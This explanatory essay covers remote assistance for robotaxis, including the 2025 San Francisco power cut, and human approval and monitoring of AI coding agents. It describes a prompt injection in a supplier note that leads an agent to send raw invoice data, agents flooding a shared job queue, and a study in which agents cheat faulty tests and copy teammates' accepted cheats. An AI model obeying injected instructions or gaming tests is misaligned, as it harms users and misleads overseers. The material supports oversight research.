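Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without a person, and interaction time is how long one intervention takes. If a car runs for 20 minutes between problems and each problem takes 2 minutes to solve, one person can look after 20 / 2 + 1 = 11 cars. Each car needs 2 minutes of attention in every 22-minute cycle, so 11 cars take up all of the person's time.

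The result depends heavily on the kind of help needed. If each problem required the 13.5 minutes of remote driving in the Berlin scenario, the formula would give 20 / 13.5 + 1, or about 2.5 vehicles.

The formula assumes that each problem arises just as the rescuer finishes the last, but real problems sometimes overlap. Suppose that the running and solving times still average 20 and 2 minutes but vary at random, following the exponential distribution commonly used in queueing theory. With 11 cars, the rescuer then solves a problem every 2.4 minutes on average. Each car gets help once every 26.3 minutes on average, running for 20 of those minutes and standing still for 6.3 instead of 2. On average, between two and three of the 11 cars are stuck at any moment, even though the rescuer is busy only 84% of the time.

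A large fleet is easier to describe by how many requests reach each rescuer. Someone who takes 2 minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. If 20 arrive, the load is 20/30, or two-thirds of capacity. With random arrivals and the same variation in solving times, the average wait before the rescuer starts on a request is:

average wait = solving time × load / (1 − load)

For 20 requests an hour, this gives 2 × 0.667 / 0.333 = 4 minutes.

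| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 10 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 80 | 267% | Grows for as long as the surge lasts |

The average wait rises by 3 minutes when requests increase from 10 to 20 an hour, but by 48 minutes when they increase from 25 to 29. If every request took exactly 2 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply near full capacity.

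At 80 requests an hour, the rescuer still handles only 30, so the queue grows by 50 an hour. A vehicle that joins after one hour has about 50 others ahead of it and will wait around 100 minutes. Even if requests then fall to 20 an hour, the queue shrinks by only ten an hour, so the backlog from a one-hour surge takes five more hours to clear.

Teams cope much better with ordinary variation than one person working alone. If four rescuers share one queue of 80 requests an hour, each has the same load as one person with 20, but the average wait falls from 4 minutes to about 34 seconds because all four are seldom busy at once. This only works if vehicles get into trouble independently. When a problem affects the whole fleet at once, all four are busy and the queue grows as it would for one person.

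### The San Francisco power cut

One such event was a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area.

Waymo later told the utilities commission that its cars crossed the dark junctions without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and responses took longer. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm but did not immediately cancel trips in progress, so some cars kept driving through the area and could still need help.

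Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. With 829 cars, that is almost two stops per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both confuse stops with cars when they describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

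Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Both figures cover many hours, and neither measures how long cars waited during the worst hour. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives on by itself counts towards the 96%.

Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the Transportation Authority. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that emergency crews had moved two more.

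Service was normal for hours, then deteriorated rapidly once requests exceeded capacity, as the queue calculation predicts. But Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each hour, how long each took to answer or how many assistants were on duty that evening. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out how far requests exceeded capacity or how many more assistants would have prevented the backlog.

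Other problems may have made the delays worse. A few days after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo might lack a good system for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff who answered requests in the order they arrived might tell a car to go while it was still blocked. They would first have to free the car in front, whose request may have come later. Blocked cars could also generate new requests, which the simple calculation leaves out.

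Smith also wondered whether the cars had lost their wireless connections or rejected the advice they received. Waymo later blamed a backlog of requests, which makes both explanations less likely for most of the stops.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence largely supports him, because Waymo had a smaller fleet when it set the rule that made cars request confirmation. A cautious rule that produces a few requests a day from a small fleet can produce hundreds from a large one. Software and management are hard to separate here, though, because the cars sent the requests when their software was uncertain at dark junctions.

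Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but they also mean fewer human checks. Whether that makes crossings more dangerous depends on how often assistants used to stop cars from making mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed. The marking also helps only with power cuts. A flood or an earthquake could cause the cars different problems, and a mobile network failure could cut them off from remote help.

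Smith also questions whether the stalled cars were really at level 4. A level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without help. If a car stops in a live lane to wait for advice, in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably better described as level 3. He wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Under such a rule, a company could not justify a stop by relying on its staff to answer promptly.

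### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles for each person on duty. Because these staff work in shifts, the company must employ more than 70 of them.

These numbers limit how much help the cars can need on an average day. If each request takes 2 minutes, Olsen and Goodrich's formula allows 43 vehicles per person only if each car runs for at least 84 minutes between requests. Each person on duty covers about 34 rides an hour but could answer only 30 two-minute requests, so the cars must need help less than once per ride on average. If a typical request takes 20 seconds, they could need it far more often. The 2 minutes is an assumption, and all seven companies refused to tell the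 senator how often their staff intervene.

About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No other company in the senator's investigation uses staff abroad. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a local driving licence but don't need an American one. Waymo also checks all assistants' driving records and criminal backgrounds, and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. Its Event Response Team works only in the United States.

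The senator objects to overseas staff partly because of the longer delay. Waymo (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Other companies reported averages between 100 and 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures.

An extra tenth of a second could matter if the assistant were driving, or if traffic around the car were changing quickly. But the stops that Waymo counted in the power cut lasted at least two minutes, 240 times the half-second that a signal typically takes to reach a centre abroad and return. Waymo's director of product management told San Francisco's supervisors that the assistants' location had played no part in the problem, and these figures support his claim. The lack of an American licence is a better reason for concern, because an assistant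 has to know rules such as when to stop for a school bus. Testing assistants on each city's traffic rules would address that concern more directly than a rule about where they live.

### What regulators require

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill to set standards for where remote assistants work, what qualifications they need and how long signals may take. The bill would also require companies to report more. San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis itself because California holds most of that power.

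California's utilities commission requires companies to report stoppages, which it defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo regarded the number of stoppages during the power cut as a trade secret and refused to reveal it at a conference in January 2026. It published the figure three weeks later but reserved the right to keep its regular reports confidential. It also told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address.

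A 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. During the power cut, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The law also lets emergency services tell robotaxis to stay out of an area. At a hearing in March, Waymo's representatives would not commit to linking the city's own "avoid the area" notices to their software, or say how many staff they had added for surges.

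The 30-second rule covers how quickly remote staff answer the phone, but firefighters need the car moved. Fire officials told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car even after a crew has reached them by phone. Regulators could also require companies to report the longest waits in their busiest hour and how long it takes to clear a car after a crew calls. A company could find its limits before the next emergency by running a drill in which hundreds of simulated cars need help at once.

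## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

A Waymo assistant who confirms that a dark junction is safe to cross is approving a machine's next action. People who work with AI agents do this much more often. Developers may make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a report on the company's coding agent.

An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take a particular action. A coding agent usually shows the command it would run or the file it would change, while an office agent might show an email and its recipient. The person allows or refuses the action, and can often tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind.

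To judge a request, the person has to know what they originally allowed, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how its earlier steps affect the result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

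Short commands can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports of file damage the paper analyses, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

An approval prompt also differs from a warning, such as a level 3 car's request to take over. An agent usually asks for approval because the action belongs to a broad category, such as running a command, whether or not anything is wrong. Nearly all its requests are therefore harmless, and when faults are that rare, even an ideal observer may miss many of them, as in the signal-detection example.

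### Careful and careless reviewers can approve at the same rate

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company's August 2026 report puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users click without reading. The approval rate can't show whether they do. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous.

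| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 9 of 10 | 21 of 990 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.3 of 10 on average | 29.7 of 990 on average | 97% |

To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous. An employer could plant some dangerous requests, then count how many dangerous and how many harmless requests each reviewer refuses.

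Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People are evidently willing to refuse an agent. But a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, so users have more to disagree with in a plan than in a command to list some files. The rejection rates could therefore differ even if people read plans and permission requests equally carefully.

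### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

Anthropic has also run a test in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the command.

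Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model used to decide whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have brought the total to 943, raising the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

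These testers were clearly less careful than the reviewer in the table, but they may not have been clicking at random. If they refused harmless prompts about 3% of the time, as ordinary users do, then refusing 13.6% of the dangerous ones means that some of them were reading the prompts. The refusal rate for harmless prompts in the experiment would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result, since 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking from their own work, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about what happened in a test environment. The later drop is also hard to interpret, because the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

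Developers describe themselves as more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

About three-quarters of them also said they check a request more closely if it would write or delete something or give the agent more privileges, and 64% said they do so if it is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it only works if the prompt shows the risk. For example, a script can delete files even if the command that starts it doesn't mention deletion.

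### Attentive people with too little information

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the contents of a prompt matter. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt and had each person judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
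| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Fatigue and the rarity of unsafe requests are unlikely to explain the errors, because there were only 12 requests and half of them were unsafe. Much of what looks like carelessness in ordinary use may therefore be a lack of information.

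Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the true effect could range from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4. In the invoice example, the organised version shows that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and leaves the user to compare that with the original instructions. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the organised version.

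Better prompts also have drawbacks. Suppose these approval rates held in a job where one request in 100 was unsafe. Over 1,000 requests, people shown the fullest version would stop about three more unsafe actions than people shown the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend 17 more seconds on each decision, which adds up to nearly five hours. A developer might accept that for a few important actions a day, but not for every command.

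### Scrutiny from one task to the next

Many developers let the agent finish its work before they check it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how well people do this over repeated tasks. Thirty-six people who knew Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect that the tests missed. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

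In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often in the second round, but recognised the defect more often. Some had learned to expect traps, as one participant said afterwards. At work, nobody reveals the silent defects after the first few tasks, so people may not improve in the same way.

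A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people had the tasks in that second order, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues regard the result as suggestive.

Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the solution. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at four or five out of five. Participants did more than run the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they did not understand what the evidence meant.

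### Shortcuts that experienced developers use

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 professional developers, most of them highly experienced. Several treated passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. The experiment shows how much harm this habit can do when the tests are not good enough, because its silent defects had passed every test that participants were given.

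Developers also judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This makes the time they spend on plans worthwhile and fits the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code. But someone who approves a good plan without checking the result will miss any step where the agent departed from it.

Others skimmed summaries, explanations and function names for anything odd. When the work involved an unfamiliar library or programming language, some simply trusted the agent, although they were least able to notice a mistake in such work. One developer had released a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

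Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce more code than people can read closely, and each correction can change code in several places, so developers have to review everything again. The interviews can't show how often the shortcuts fail, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Developers do know the risk, though, and in a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern.

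### Fewer prompts

One remedy for too many prompts is to show fewer, in the hope that people will read the rest. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

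| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person set standing rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, so the first two groups judged the same seven. The second group saw far fewer prompts but did not refuse more of these actions. But people in the first group spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions, which may be too little time to cause the fatigue that fewer prompts are meant to relieve.

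Standing rules did worse, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already dealt with the danger. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to the group with standing rules.

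Many people cut down on approval prompts themselves if nobody does it for them. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any program, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Software could also learn to answer permission requests as the user would. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues used the choices of 205 people to predict whether a user would let an agent share particular data. Their system's predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time when their confidence scores were highest. But a system trained on a tired user's decisions would learn to approve too much. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

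### Screening by a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. Anthropic began making it the default for most subscribers in August 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reviews them.

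In Anthropic's earlier tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would then stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If it referred every blocked action to a person, about one request in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, so each prompt would be much closer to a warning. But the person would never see the two dangerous actions the classifier missed.

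When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But people choose their mode and may use auto mode for different work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in one mode, which would lower that mode's percentage even if the amount of harm were the same. The experiment with the planted command is better evidence because it compared people and the classifier on the same commands.

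### Saving people for irreversible actions

In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends that a person make the final decision before an agent changes valuable production data, moves money or sends sensitive information outside the organisation, but not before routine, low-risk actions. Yan's results give this policy some indirect support, because people who judged every action did weigh consequences when the prompt stated them plainly. They approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post saying that the user was travelling only 21% of the time.

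Something still has to sort the serious actions from the routine ones. Yan built a classifier to label tools by their consequences, but it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a category that a simulated user had forbidden. Context can also make a routine action serious, as when the agent sends an ordinary-looking file to the auditor.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, networks and tools an agent can reach. It is the nearest equivalent to automatic train protection because it works whether or not anybody is paying attention. AWS recommends enforcing these limits outside the agent, because an attacker's hidden instructions can override rules that exist only in the agent's own instructions. AWS gives no figures for how much harm this prevents.

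Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability must be configured, and that a task requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. That greater willingness is reasonable for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox, but an email that leaves it needs as much scrutiny as it would without a sandbox.

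### Friction and planted tests

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for slowing people down at important moments, training them to recognise fatigue and rotating them out of the role. They do not test these measures. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest and approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests, but the fullest prompt also gave them more information. People doing a search task still missed rare targets when Wolfe's group simply made them answer more slowly. A delay is therefore more likely to help if people have something useful to examine during it.

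Planted tests are easier to use with agents than on a railway. Anthropic's experiment needed only a change to the text on the screen, and approving the fake command did no harm. If one prompt in 50 were a test, a developer who answered 200 prompts a day would see four tests a day, or 80 in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to estimate the share of tests the developer catches to within about 11 percentage points.

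It is less certain that such tests would also keep people alert. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that the effect of a visible failure may fade after a single success, so the tests might have to be frequent. They could also teach people to recognise the fakes, or make them refuse more harmless requests, as bursts of frequent targets did in the search experiments.

### Whether to keep asking

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, rejects repeated approval as a safeguard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares approvers to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. He would rather restrict what each agent can do, give it its own identity in the logs, and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the outcome. AWS adds that reflexive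 approval shifts liability to people who have been "placed in a position to fail".

The best reason to keep some approvals is that users know what they want. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", for example, has not said whether it may overwrite the shared history of the code, but can answer that at once. Anthropic says that auto mode cannot replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and advises people to review important changes to production systems themselves.

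Amazon added reviews by senior engineers after outages that internal documents linked partly to AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident had directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Separately, AWS recommends running coding agents in sandboxes and having a person approve the proposed changes before they reach production. The reviewer then makes one larger decision instead of many small ones, and has a better chance of seeing the combined effect. But the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also reviewing finished work, and they missed most of the silent defects. The reviewer also needs tests that check the actual requirements, and enough time to run them.

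AWS proposes relaxing approval gradually. An organisation would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then give the agent more freedom on tasks where the record is good. If the person approves nearly everything, their agreement with the agent is weak evidence that it can safely be given more freedom. The organisation would then have to rely on the outcomes, and on bad requests planted to test whether the person objects.

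## Supervising AI agents that work for hours or in teams

When an agent no longer needs approval for each action, its user can set a goal and do something else. The user returns when the agent has a question, when they want to check on it, or when the work is finished. They then have to judge a large product without having seen most of the work. This is the observer's role, the last of the five levels for AI agents, although in practice, observers can usually redirect an agent as well as stop it.

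A person who checks on a running agent briefly acts as a constant supervisor, and one who returns to answer its question acts as a fallback on request. The person may also have to judge the agent's finished work, which has no close equivalent in transport because passengers can easily see whether a train has arrived.

### A two-week coding run

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes a run from early 2026 that shows how these tasks fit together. Sixteen agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini asked for a compiler that could build the core of the Linux operating system and specified a few points of the compiler's design.

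Each agent worked in a closed environment without internet access or permission prompts. It claimed a task by writing a small file that named the task, did the work and merged the result into the shared code. A fresh session then started on the next task. In two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

Carlini had to watch for problems that an approval prompt would not have revealed. Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic tests that blocked such changes. When the agents started on Linux itself, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Only comparing the agents showed that they were duplicating work, because each would have looked busy on its own.

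To separate them, Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to translate most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to translate the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in the files that the agents' compiler had translated. This let different agents look for different bugs.

Taking over was hardest at the end of the project. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes kept breaking other features. Anyone who takes over such a project has days rather than seconds, but has to understand 100,000 lines of code that they did not write. The agents kept progress notes to orient each new session, and these could also help a person if they are accurate.

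The finished compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and could compile a working version of the video game Doom. But it relied on the existing compiler GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, because its own output for that stage was almost twice the permitted size. A test that checked only whether Linux started would have missed this. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in commercial software, warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.6, which the agents ran on, but a better compiler would be no easier to check by reading its code.

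### How long agents run and how often people step in

Most people leave agents alone for much less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined turns in Claude Code, which run from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest one in 1,000 turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Someone who starts 100 turns a day would have a turn that long about once every two working weeks.

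Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it. But experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more time to interrupt in each turn. Interruptions also don't always correct mistakes. Users were providing missing technical information or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many errors either group missed.

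On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. A user who leaves depends on these questions much as a level 3 driver depends on the request to take over. The number of questions doesn't reveal how often the agent should have asked but carried on.

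Anthropic also had a model classify 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. About 0.8% of the actions, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible. Anthropic could not see safeguards outside its own service, so people may have reviewed more of this work than these figures include. The data are from before auto mode became Claude Code's default.

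### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The best-documented long run by AI agents produced far more work than anyone could read. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and Anthropic published the agents' proof in September 2026.

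A small team at the company started the run, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as to finish a theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

The proof has 13 million lines. At one line a second for eight hours a day, Peng would have needed about 450 days to read it. But he could check that the goal was right, see which parts the agents had finished, and notice where they were stuck.

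Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University that records how theorems depend on each other (DAPLab, 2026). As in the compiler project, people contributed most by changing how the agents divided the work.

Lean checked the mathematics. During the run, the platform tested each theorem's proof separately and assumed that the other theorems it used were true, so two theorems could each pass by relying on the other. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on an unproved step or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Another program confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one, and a second, independent checker accepted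 the whole proof.

The agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false statement, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. If both had missed the error, the agents might have wasted hours trying to prove the statement, but Lean would not have accepted a proof. The result did not depend on the agents' judgement, so Peng could leave the reviewing to them even though they made mistakes.

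Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether it is useful to anyone. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude noted that about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file. An update to Lean and its main library required individual repairs to 5,672 files. If the goal had been a library for mathematicians to read and reuse, someone would still have had to judge the result.

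*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents repeated the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. They had a head start because they were given a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the approach and 47 results from the first proof. One person dividing the 28.7 hours equally among the agents would have had less than two minutes for each. Instead, every agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked each command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards.

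### When agents fail together

The formula for how many vehicles one person can supervise assumes that problems arrive one at a time. Suppose a person supervises 20 agents, each with a 5% chance of needing help in any hour, and each problem takes ten minutes to solve. Each agent then runs for about 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, between problems. The formula gives a limit of 1,200 / 10 + 1 = 121 agents, so supervising 20 should be easy.

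If the agents fail independently, five or more will need help in the same hour about once every 400 hours. If a shared weakness makes them fail together, all 20 will need help in the same hour once every 20 hours. The average number of problems is the same in both cases, but when all 20 fail together, the last agent will wait more than three hours for help.

A power cut in San Francisco gave hundreds of robotaxis the same problem. Agents that run on the same model can have the same problem without any such event, because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name. In another, agents that shared a limited job queue all tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and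 the system accepted 117.

These agents had nearly identical instructions, and Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more. But a company that runs 20 copies of one coding agent on one project comes fairly close to reproducing the test conditions.

Shared weaknesses also make agreement between agents less reassuring. If three agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single agent.

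Discussion among agents doesn't necessarily help either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among them. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. When a supervisor sees four agents agree, the agents may therefore all be relying on the same evidence.

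### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer that the test required.

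In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. The table combines results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
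| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

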